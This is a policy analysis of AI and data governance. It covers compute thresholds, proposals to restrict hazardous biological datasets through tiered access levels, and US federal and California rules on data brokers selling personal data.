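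Data and compute are therefore not independent inputs. A developer with few chips can obtain the results of someone else's computation as a text file, but whoever runs the teacher model can refuse to supply it. American companies have tried to withhold this data. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. The White House later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

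If each of the 16 million exchanges allegedly used for distillation contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3. That is plenty for fine-tuning but far too little for pre-training, so the accused companies still needed chips and a large general dataset to build the models they were improving.

### Could regulators simply lower the thresholds?

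To cover a typical face-recognition network or battlefield detector, the EU would have to lower its threshold about a millionfold, to roughly 10^19 FLOP. One A100 chip at full speed performs that many operations in nine hours. The rule would then apply to students' coursework, hospital research projects and many small companies, and it would still not account for which faces an operator had put in the gallery.

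*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) makes a related argument about running models. Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, simulated campaigns based on real cases. These included a network of fake accounts that had posted about 65,000 divisive tweets around the Brexit referendum, an email fraud against a company with 1,000 employees, telephone fraud with a cloned voice, and the production of 100,000 fake nude images. Puri measured the computation that text, image and speech models use for each kind of output, then added it up for each campaign. Because the details were uncertain, he varied them over thousands of combinations and widened the resulting range tenfold in both directions.

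Most of the campaigns could run on a single high-end Apple computer or one Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been enough for even the highest estimates.

All this assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved it. His main evidence is a survey of more than 5,000 open models, in which the size needed for a given average test score fell about tenfold in a year. Developers sometimes tune models to do well on such tests, so the real improvement may be smaller. The assumption is reasonable for fake images and cloned voices, which small models already produce convincingly, but it would be much harder to defend for breaking into a well-secured network.

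Puri also compares the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and reports that each use needs more computation than any of the campaigns. His own numbers do not quite support that. The table gives his estimates for the ordinary uses. The figure for the fake accounts comes from his settings for post length, number of posts and model size, at two operations per parameter per token.

| Task | Trillions of operations |
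|---|---|
| Fake accounts writing 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Transcribing a 20-seat call centre for a day | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for a day | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training one system that recommends advertisements | 1 million to 10 million |

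Two of the ordinary tasks need less computation than the fake accounts, although the email figure seems too low because of a multiplication error. A thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each produce 10 million tokens, not the 800,000 that Puri gives. With the corrected figure, screening email takes about as much computation as the smallest version of the disinformation campaign.

The harmful campaign uses an amount of computation in the middle of the range for ordinary work, so no limit on computation could stop it without also stopping a biology laboratory or an advertising company. This weaker conclusion is enough to answer the question about thresholds. Puri accepts that compute limits still help where harm grows with scale, as with mass surveillance and swarms of autonomous drones.

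### A lower threshold for biological data

The Biden administration's 2023 executive order set a separate threshold for biological models. It required reporting for most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. Because the lower threshold depended on the type of data, a regulator could make it a thousand times lower without covering small chatbots or image models.

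The following estimates mostly use the rule of six operations per parameter per token, with one letter of DNA or one amino acid as a token:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model | 6 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10^23 | On the line |
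| AlphaFold 2 | Less than 10^23 | No |
| Largest protein model trained by Maiwald and colleagues | 5.7 × 10^21 | No |

The order was no longer in force when Evo 2 came out in 2025, but even this threshold would have tracked the hazard poorly. It would have covered the larger Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect people out of the training data, but exempted a protein model trained on all the viral proteins in the public databases using a seventeenth of the permitted compute. Restoring the missing proteins to the training data of one of Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models would have left it just as far below the threshold.

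The drug-design software that proposed toxic molecules falls outside the rule for a different reason, which is that it was trained on data about small molecules and their toxicity rather than biological sequences. The clause would not have applied to it at any amount of compute. Because the clause covers only models trained "mainly" on biological sequences, a developer could also avoid it by adding ordinary text until sequences made up less than half the training data. The model would then have to pass 10^26 before anyone had to report it.

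The order did show that a law can tie a compute threshold to a kind of data, and that developers can tell whether it applies to them. A better version would define the hazardous data more precisely, for example as measurements of how mutations affect viruses that infect people. The threshold could then be very low, because few developers would have such data. But whether the rule covered a model would depend mainly on its training data, and the compute threshold would do little except exempt the smallest experiments.

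### Why keep thresholds at all?

A regulator who gives up on compute thresholds needs another way to choose which models to examine. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, argues that the alternatives are worse. A regulator can count a model's users or assess its impact only after release, when the harm may already have happened. Testing every model directly would be more accurate, but large companies could afford it far more easily than start-ups. A compute threshold costs almost nothing to apply and exempts nearly all developers.

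Testing is more work than it may seem. AISI needed five months, a specialist security company and advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to build one range, and two models solved it at the first attempt. Hawkins and colleagues counted more than 34,000 models tagged as depicting celebrities on Civitai alone. No agency could seriously evaluate each one, and there would be little point because it is already clear what they do. Transformer agrees that thresholds are a poor tool against sexual deepfakes and that other rules should deal with them.

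The essay defends compute thresholds for what it calls anticipated risks, abilities that no model has yet but that the next generation may acquire. The hacking tests fit this argument well, because a dangerous new skill appeared first in the leading general models. Looking for it in face-recognition networks would have made little sense. The argument is much weaker for dangers that already exist in small models, because it is too late to catch their first appearance.

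Transformer also suggests ways to adapt the threshold, such as counting the compute used in reinforcement learning or in running the model. Another is to cover any model whose abilities match those of models above the threshold, as some versions of SB 1047 did. That would include a student model that had learned from a powerful teacher model. But a developer may not know whether its model qualifies without running the tests that the threshold was meant to let it skip.

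Regulators also have to decide whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. A threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability would have to fall tenfold over that period, and would cover more small developers each year. A threshold meant to cover only the leading companies would have to rise as their models grow, and other developers could then train models with the dangerous ability without reaching it.

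## How could access to dangerous datasets be controlled?

A rule that singles out models by their training data takes effect only once a developer has the data. Regulators could act earlier by controlling who gets a dangerous dataset. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes ways to do this and explains why it is hard. Any number of people can use the same dataset, and perfect copies cost almost nothing to make. Data are also easier to hide than chips. At a thousand characters each, the 5,600 viral measurements that Wei and colleagues used would take up 5.6 megabytes, which is small enough to email.

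Developers can also increasingly generate data instead of collecting it. Hausenloy and colleagues reason that a model kept from learning a dangerous ability can't write training data that teaches that ability, so the main risk comes from developers outside the rules. This argument is more convincing for records of facts than for skills. Moonshot's filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro is still good at breaking into software, and records of its successful attempts could train another model to do the same.

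### Recalling a dataset after release

In 2016 Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, the celebrity collection that Zhu and colleagues called MS1M, for research on face recognition. It contained images of 100,000 people, including journalists and privacy campaigners as well as film stars, without their consent. Microsoft took it offline in 2019, but other groups had already downloaded it, cleaned it and published their own versions. Zhu and colleagues still trained networks on it for their 2021 paper.

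*Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or two other collections of pictures of people. It found that researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M after it was withdrawn, often through derived versions. Networks trained on it also remained available, so a developer could benefit from the photographs without having a copy.

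LAION-5B was harder to check because of its size. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 as a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. Developers trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. That is one suspect entry in 1.8 million, so an inspector checking 10,000 random entries would almost certainly have found none.

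LAION withdrew the list and published a repaired version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of the IWF and other child-protection groups. Anyone with an old copy could use the new version to find and delete the same entries. But people with old copies had to choose to do this, and it did not change the models that developers had already trained.

Withdrawing a dataset after release discourages researchers who care about the rules and prevents some new downloads. But withdrawal works fully only if everyone with a copy deletes it, whereas before release a single holder can refuse access to everyone else.

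### Five controls on producers, sellers and developers

One of the five main proposals from Hausenloy and colleagues is for data producers to hide a unique string of characters, called a canary token, in a document. The producer would register the string with a regulator, which would pass it privately to model developers. Developers would have to search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a finished model can reproduce the string, its developer probably trained on the document anyway.

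Canary tokens are easy to add and can help careful developers avoid mistakes, but they aren't foolproof. BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, contains a canary string, yet OpenAI reported in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench in the training data. A developer who wants to train on a dangerous document can delete the string. If the register of strings leaked, it could also help an attacker search for hazardous documents.

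Mandatory filtering would require developers to remove harmful material before training. A government agency would set the criteria and auditors would check the filters. The protein experiments showed that fine-tuning can undo this with little compute if the missing data are public. Yet AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. Deciding what counts as harmful is also hard. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a model may need to see racist text to recognise racism.

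The third proposal, mandatory reporting, would require developers and data vendors to disclose their pre-training and fine-tuning datasets to an auditor, including the sources, composition and filtering. This could address a problem raised in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, that outsiders can't easily judge what a model may be able to do if its training data are secret. But governments would need staff who can assess the reports, and records that look harmless individually can still be dangerous in combination.

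Hausenloy and colleagues would also exempt developers below a size or spending threshold. That would spare small companies the paperwork but bring back the main weakness of compute thresholds, because a specialised model can be cheap to train. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes a more suitable trigger for biological models. Developers would have to weigh a model's risks and benefits if they planned to train it on sensitive biological data or could reasonably expect it to gain a dangerous ability.

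Companies have more reason to accept better dataset security than any other proposal, since they already want to keep valuable data from competitors. Developers and vendors would encrypt their datasets, limit who can open them and protect the programs that generate synthetic data. These measures can't protect material that is already public, and an employee with legitimate access can still copy a file. Attackers can also extract some training data by querying a finished model, and Hausenloy and colleagues see few established defences against this.

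Finally, data vendors would carry out know-your-customer checks, as banks do to prevent money laundering. They would verify who is buying certain data, keep records and disclose the buyer's identity to the government. A buyer could evade the checks by using a front company or splitting a large order into small ones. If the checks applied only to large orders, they would also miss small but dangerous datasets, such as a few thousand viral measurements. People could still download data from free websites without being checked, unless the rule covered those sites too.

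Hausenloy and colleagues suggest introducing canary tokens first, then reporting and customer checks, and finally, if necessary, mandatory filtering and security. This order keeps early costs low but works poorly for the most dangerous data. A regulator could learn from a canary token that a developer had trained on a secret dataset, but by then the data would have leaked. For unreleased data, security should come first.

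### Biosecurity Data Levels

A more selective proposal came out of the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help AI create biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels despite the similar name. *Science* published a version of the proposal in February 2026.

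| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and survival outdoors, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users with hardware security keys |
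| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approved uses, in a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural forms | Screening before access, in a trusted research environment with the strictest monitoring |

Each level adds controls to those of the level below. At the lower levels, users can export data, but the provider records each access and looks for unusual behaviour, such as a large download in the week before a user leaves their job. Providers of more sensitive data could add watermarks to trace leaked copies, or plant fake records that no legitimate project should need. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are immature. For example, watermarks may not survive editing, and hiding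 the raw data from users throughout their research "may be very difficult or impossible".

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their code to run in a secure facility called a trusted research environment, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. But such facilities have little experience with large AI training runs, which need many more chips than most statistical analyses of medical data.

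Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid users from taking away the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. This would close a gap in Ukraine's arrangement for battlefield footage, which presumably lets companies keep the detectors they train. But the ban would make it harder for other laboratories to check or improve a model, because they couldn't download it and would have to apply to use it inside the facility.

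An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, which would apply to private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. The rules would specify virus families, measurements and quantities so that two committees would classify the same dataset the same way. Scientists would get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. Congress would fund a shared research environment so that small laboratories could comply.

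The rules would cover only newly created data. This avoids a futile attempt to recall published virus sequences, but it limits what BDL-1 can achieve. The best controlled evidence that missing data weaken a biological model concerns protein sequences, many of which are already in public databases. The strictest controls would apply to measurements of what viruses do, where there is less experimental evidence that withholding data weakens AI models. Restricting these measurements may still be more useful, because laboratories have yet to make many of them and each one takes skilled work.

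Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that a model's abilities depend closely on the information in its data. They expect measurements of spread or immune evasion to matter most, because cells and whole organisms are too complex to predict from genomes alone. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generalise widely from unrestricted data, the levels will need revision. Maiwald and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, since laboratory data on non-viral proteins restored part of the ability that their filter had removed.

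### Working precedents

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has restricted access to human genetic data for years, mainly to protect privacy. Researchers apply to use the data for a specific project, and a committee of agency staff decides whether to approve them. Approved users may not share the data with anyone not covered by the application. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) extends this restriction to generative models trained on the data by treating their parameters as derived from the data. Users may therefore share a model only with approved collaborators and must delete it when the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project to keep using it.

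The NIH rule is a clear precedent for controlling a model through its training data, whatever the model's size. But its purpose is narrower than that of the Biosecurity Data Levels, because NIH is concerned that a model could reveal someone's genetic records, not that it could acquire a dangerous skill.

A draft NIH policy (2025) would also set minimum standards for any repository holding controlled human data. The repository would have to review requests before granting access, not just ask users to register. It would also have to verify who is asking, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a recognised security standard. Bloomfield and colleagues value the agency's experience but note that its committees can take months to decide, some decisions seem arbitrary, and applicants have little chance of appeal.

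GISAID, a database of virus sequences that began with influenza in 2008, has lighter controls. Users identify themselves and agree not to republish the sequences or use them without crediting the laboratories that supplied them. These rules were meant to encourage countries to share data, not to prevent misuse. Laboratories contributed more than 15 million virus sequences during the COVID-19 pandemic, so data can be shared on a very large scale even when users must register.

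Data is also hard to take back once others have downloaded it. In early 2023, Chinese scientists uploaded to GISAID genetic data from swabs taken at the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. Researchers elsewhere downloaded the files before GISAID removed them from view at the contributors' request. Those researchers found genetic material from raccoon dogs in samples that had also tested positive for the virus, and published their analysis. The public benefited, but a dangerous dataset could be copied just as easily.

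UK Biobank, the health study whose records Shmatko and colleagues used to train Delphi-2M, holds data on half a million volunteers. For years it let approved researchers download copies of the data with names removed. In 2024 it began moving researchers to an online platform where they could analyse the data without downloading it, but copies already downloaded stayed on computers around the world. The Guardian reported in March 2026 that researchers had repeatedly put volunteers' records online by mistake, often when publishing their code.

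The next month, the British government told Parliament that sellers had advertised Biobank data on Alibaba's shopping sites in China. UK Biobank traced the listings to three research institutions with approved access and suspended those institutions. In both cases the researchers had obtained the data legitimately, so checking identities before granting access did not prevent the leaks, although it helped to find the institutions responsible. A facility that releases only checked results would have offered better protection.

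### From a laboratory to an approved training run

Suppose the Biosecurity Data Levels became law, and a university laboratory planned to measure how 40,000 small changes to proteins from a family of human viruses affect antibody recognition. The laboratory would work with isolated proteins, not live viruses, and would hope to help vaccine designers anticipate new variants. This example is invented, but its steps follow Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal.

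Before collecting any data, the head of the laboratory answers questions in the Board's classification tool. The viruses infect people and the measurements concern immune evasion, so the tool suggests BDL-3. A regional committee confirms that level by its deadline. The laboratory could appeal if it disagreed.

The results may change the classification. If the family could cause a pandemic, and some altered proteins evade antibodies better than any known natural form, the records of those proteins fit the description of BDL-4. Because nobody could know this for certain before the experiment, the laboratory would need to store all its results securely from the first day and have them classified again before sharing them.

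The laboratory places the data in a trusted research environment and publishes a paper with the method and summary statistics. A vaccine researcher at another university reads it and asks to train a model on the full dataset. The facility verifies her identity, and reviewers examine her project and institution. She signs an agreement that limits her to that project and prohibits harmful uses.

She then submits her code and an openly available protein model. Staff load both onto an isolated machine, where she fine-tunes the model without downloading any of the data. If the training takes about as long as Maiwald and colleagues' largest run, the computation costs less than $100. The run is too small to reach a compute threshold, but she could not have done it without permission to use the data.

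When the run ends, the researcher asks to take three files out of the facility. The first contains the model's average accuracy, which the output checkers release. The second contains the model's weights, which must stay inside. The third lists the changes most likely to help a virus evade immunity. She needs this list to design a better vaccine, but somebody else could use it to choose more dangerous variants. The checkers might tell her to continue the vaccine design inside the facility and release only the finished design.

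This last decision requires expertise, so checking a customer's identity isn't enough. The facility is useless to vaccine researchers if the checkers release too little, but releasing too much could give away the most dangerous conclusions even while the raw data stays protected. The system also can't stop an insider from copying the original results, or a laboratory in another country from repeating the experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

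### Objections from open science

Because speed matters most during an outbreak, Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post broadly sympathetic to the proposal, argues that this exception would have been hardest to apply when it was most needed. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how it enters human cells, and vaccine companies were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A committee would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was.

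The objection is weaker for the genome, which would fall under BDL-1. Managed access at that level could resemble GISAID's registration, which did not prevent mass sharing. The objection is stronger for measurements of immune evasion, which could fall under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The Board could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance that certain events, such as a set number of confirmed cases in several countries, automatically lift the restrictions. However, a false alarm could then make a dangerous dataset permanently public.

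Scientists also have professional reasons to publish openly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), from the same blog, explains that university promotion committees reward papers, public code and downloadable models, and would probably give little credit for a model released under managed access. The post is about AI tools, but a scientist who shares a dataset through a restricted facility could face the same problem. Funders and universities could count controlled sharing as a publication, although open-source software took years to gain recognition, according to the post.

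Cost is another concern. The medical informatics association AMIA (2026) warned in its comments on the NIH draft that prescriptive security standards would be a burden for institutions with few resources. A publicly funded research environment would partly answer this objection, though Bloomfield and colleagues expect users to pay fees towards the cost of secure computing on the scale of AI training.

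Restrictions could also make models worse. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive AI systems start from models trained on enormous amounts of general data. However, Bloomfield and colleagues would keep most biological data open, and the narrowest filters in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments removed very little of the training data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the BDL proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the sensitive data, but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

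Controlling access to a few datasets could make it safer to release models openly. A developer could publish a filtered model such as Evo 2 with less risk if people couldn't get the data needed for fine-tuning. For this to work, the restricted data must be hard to replace, which is more likely for new laboratory measurements than for genomes already online.

### Has anyone adopted the levels?

No government or research funder is known to have adopted the Biosecurity Data Levels. Recent American policy restricts related kinds of data and research. A draft NIH policy covers human data but excludes research that produces only non-human data, so it would not cover most pathogen measurements. The agency also proposed removing non-human genomes from its existing policy on sharing genomic data.

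The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in specified ways, such as increasing their ability to spread or disrupting immunity to them. The funding ban may reduce the supply of BDL-4 data, since such experiments could produce it. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents with AI models, unless the research involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern.

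The policy does allow some control over information in individual projects. Researchers whose work might become dangerous must submit a plan to reduce the risks, which can include stronger cybersecurity and limits on sharing results. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and a White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology. The guidance or the group's work could lead to rules for datasets. In May, *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposed a managed access framework for American biological data, partly because the data are scattered across systems that do not work well together. More laboratories may join a common system to solve that problem than to prevent misuse.

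## What can rules on data brokers and bulk personal data achieve?

The Biosecurity Data Levels are still a proposal, but the United States already has a numerical threshold for personal data. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that would give certain countries large amounts of data about Americans. The rule applies when a dataset covers enough people or devices, regardless of how much computing power the buyer has.

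### A threshold counted in people and phones

The rule names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies that are based in those countries or at least half owned by entities there, non-US individuals who live there, and non-US employees of those governments and companies. In a fact sheet, the Justice Department warns that these countries could use the data for blackmail and espionage and to intimidate activists and journalists, and that AI helps them exploit the data.

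Each type of data has its own threshold in the rule's text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025):

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as faces and voice prints | 1,000 people |
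| Locations accurate to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

If a dataset mixes several types of data, the lowest of their thresholds applies. Sales between the same seller and buyer over 12 months count together toward the threshold. The rules cover any amount of location data from certain sensitive government areas, and any amount of data that a seller markets as being about current or recent government staff, including soldiers.

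The rule prohibits selling or licensing bulk data to anyone it covers. It also prohibits nearly every deal that gives them bulk genetic data. Jobs, supplier contracts and investments that involve other bulk data are legal if the American company meets security requirements. For example, a company that has turned public photographs into face templates may hire a database manager who lives in China only if it meets those requirements. The rule does not cover the photographs themselves if they are freely available to the public.

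Heim and Koessler worried that data vary too much in type and quality to serve easily as a trigger. The rule sets different thresholds for different types of data, but it doesn't measure quality. Location records from a thousand phones count the same whether they date from last week or from 2019. Anonymised and encrypted data count in full, which makes sense given how easily de Montjoye and colleagues singled out people in phone records without names.

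The thresholds are also low compared with the datasets used to train known models. Shmatko and colleagues trained their disease model, Delphi-2M, on about 400,000 medical histories, forty times the threshold for health records. A Chinese company could not legally buy that many from one American seller, but it could buy 10,000 from each of 41 sellers because the rule adds up sales only between the same two parties. The rule bans deals designed to evade it, but a seller who doesn't know about the other 40 isn't evading it.

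### One sale under the rule

Suppose a broker in Virginia holds location trails, without names, from phones around Washington. In January it sells the trails of 900 phones to an advertising company in Shanghai. The bulk data rule does not apply because the sale is below the threshold of 1,000 devices. In June the broker sells the same company trails from 400 other phones. The second sale is illegal because it brings the 12-month total to 1,300.

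The June sale would bring in $48 if trails cost 12 cents each, the price Sherman's team at Duke University paid for some military records. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A deliberate violation can lead to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

Small changes to the example give different results. If the broker advertised the phones as belonging to soldiers, the rule would bar it from selling even one trail. If the buyer were in Germany, the broker could sell any number, as long as the contract forbade reselling the data to the six countries and the broker reported any breach within 14 days of learning of it. If the buyer were American, the rule would not apply at all.

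The January sale also shows that a bulk threshold limits how many people a foreign state can study at once but doesn't protect individuals in a small dataset. With 900 trails, the buyer could probably identify the homes and workplaces of most of the phones' owners, and any one of them might be a dissident whom the buyer's government wants to find.

### When a model counts as data

In one of the rule's examples, the American subsidiary of a company in a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health records, and the chatbot can reproduce some of those records if a user asks in the right way. The subsidiary then licenses the chatbot to its parent company. The rule treats the license as a prohibited sale of data, even though no file of records changes hands, because the subsidiary knew or should have known that the parent could extract the records.

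This reasoning covers models that can reproduce their training records, but apparently not a model that has only learned to predict illness from them. Such a model doesn't give its user access to the data. The rule would stop the subsidiary from sending the records abroad to train such a model. In another of its examples, the rule prohibits an American company from selling its cars' location data to a foreign parent company that wants to develop AI. But if the subsidiary trained the model in the United States and exported only the parameters, the parent could gain much of the capability without receiving any records.

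All of the rule's requirements, including yearly independent audits for restricted deals, have been in force since October 2025. Anderson and colleagues describe enforcement as "active", but the cases they cite are private lawsuits, not penalties from the Justice Department. The plaintiffs accuse advertising companies of intercepting people's communications and passing data to firms linked to the six countries. Federal wiretap law normally allows an interception if one party consents, unless its purpose is to commit a crime or civil wrong. The plaintiffs argue that breaking the bulk data rule counts as such a purpose. In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois allowed one of these cases, against Index Exchange, to proceed.

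### The 2024 law on foreign adversaries

An older law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, would have prohibited the January sale. It took effect in June 2024 and applies however few people the data covers. It forbids data brokers to provide sensitive data about identifiable Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any entity those countries control. Orrick's *FTC warns data brokers of possible violations* (2026) lists health, financial, genetic, biometric and location data among the types covered. The law's definition of control includes companies based in those countries, so the broker could not legally have sold the Shanghai advertiser even one trail that it could reasonably link to a person.

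The law applies only to brokers, meaning companies that sell data they did not collect from the people it describes. It does not cover a phone app that sells its own users' locations, but the bulk data rule does. The law and the rule therefore fill some of each other's gaps, though an app with 900 users could fall outside both.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces the 2024 law. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement* noted that in mid-2025, a year after the law took effect, the FTC had not publicly brought a case under it. On 9 February 2026 the agency sent warning letters to 13 brokers. Some had apparently offered information about people's military status, according to Biometric Update's *FTC issues warning letters on transfers of sensitive US personal data*. The Duke researchers had bought this kind of data three years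 earlier. Warning letters may persuade careless brokers, but they are unlikely to deter those that knowingly sell to front companies.

### California's single deletion request

Federal rules on foreign buyers do not cover domestic sales of personal data. California has gone further by letting residents have their data deleted. Its Delete Act requires data brokers to register every January and, since 1 August 2026, to collect deletion requests from a state website at least every 45 days. After a single request, every registered broker must delete the data it holds on that resident, with limited exceptions. The duty extends to the broker's service providers and contractors, according to *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* by CalPrivacy, the state agency that runs the site.

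The previous system asked people to write to each company separately, which few did. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that 145 brokers reported no deletion requests in their filings with the state, and another 130 reported fewer than 100. Most people have never heard of these companies. MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reported that more than 500,000 Californians had signed up for the single request by late August 2026. That is a big improvement but still only about one resident in 80. A tracking system can work without those people, and a model trained on everyone else's data would hardly change.

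The possible penalties are large. A broker owes $200 per request per day for each deletion it fails to make. Barnes & Thornburg's *California’s DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live* (2026) calculates that a broker that ignored 5,000 matching requests for one 45-day period could owe 5,000 × 45 × $200 = $45 million. The penalties so far have been much smaller, mostly for failing to register:

| Company | Penalty | Main violation |
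|---|---|---|
| SalesIntel | $36,400 | Late registration |
| Cybba | $52,400 | Failure to register |
| LocateSmarter | $110,490 | Failure to register; obstructing opt-outs |
| General Motors | $12.75 million | Sharing data from connected cars |

LocateSmarter had required people to provide part of their Social Security number before it would stop selling their data, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). SalesIntel offers more than 200 million professional contacts and a tool that identifies visitors to a client's website, according to CalPrivacy (2026). SalesIntel's fine would buy about 300,000 records at 12 cents each, so it can hardly change the economics of a business that size. The General Motors penalty, which CalPrivacy won with the state's attorney general and local prosecutors, is more likely to have an effect.

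CalPrivacy has brought more than a dozen cases against unregistered brokers. Its enforcement chief, Michael Macko, said in May, "I am not convinced that we have all of the data brokers," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026). The agency reported in August that only about 30 per cent of registered brokers had begun processing requests, according to Safar in *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?*, a blog post from a company that sells compliance software. The first 45-day period had not yet ended, so the rest were not necessarily breaking the law. The industry has asked for lenient enforcement in the first year, and a newly passed law shortens the period to 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

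### Disclosing sales to AI developers

An amendment of October 2025, SB 361, bears most directly on AI. When brokers register, they must report whether in the past year they sold consumers' data to, or shared it with, a generative AI developer, a foreign actor, a law enforcement agency, or the federal or a state government (Orrick, 2025). The first results came out in March 2026. *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that more than 500 brokers had registered, and that some reported sales to AI firms, the federal government and foreign adversaries. *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that about 110 said they collected precise locations.

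The brokers supply these answers themselves, and the answers are not always right. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, listed 33 brokers that had reported sales to foreign actors. California law defines foreign actors as the same four countries as the 2024 federal act. Within two days, seven of the brokers had told EPIC that they made no such sales and that their registrations contained mistakes. The other 26 were not necessarily breaking federal law, because it covers only sensitive data.

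A broker has to report only whether it sold data to an AI developer. A regulator could use this to decide which brokers to question, but not to identify which model was trained on which records. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal for mandatory reporting would go further by covering developers as well as vendors.

### The FTC's location-data cases

The FTC can also act against brokers that sell only to Americans, under its general power to stop unfair and deceptive business practices. Between 2022 and early 2025 it took action against at least five companies that sold location data. It sued Kochava in August 2022 for selling data that could be used to trace people to abortion clinics, places of worship and shelters. A judge dismissed the first complaint but let a revised one proceed in February 2024.

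Other companies settled. In January 2024 X-Mode Social, by then called Outlogic, became the first broker to accept an FTC ban on selling sensitive location data. The FTC alleged that people X-Mode tracked through phone apps did not know it sold their locations to government contractors for national security work. InMarket settled the same month, and Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics settled in December. Gravy had claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion devices.

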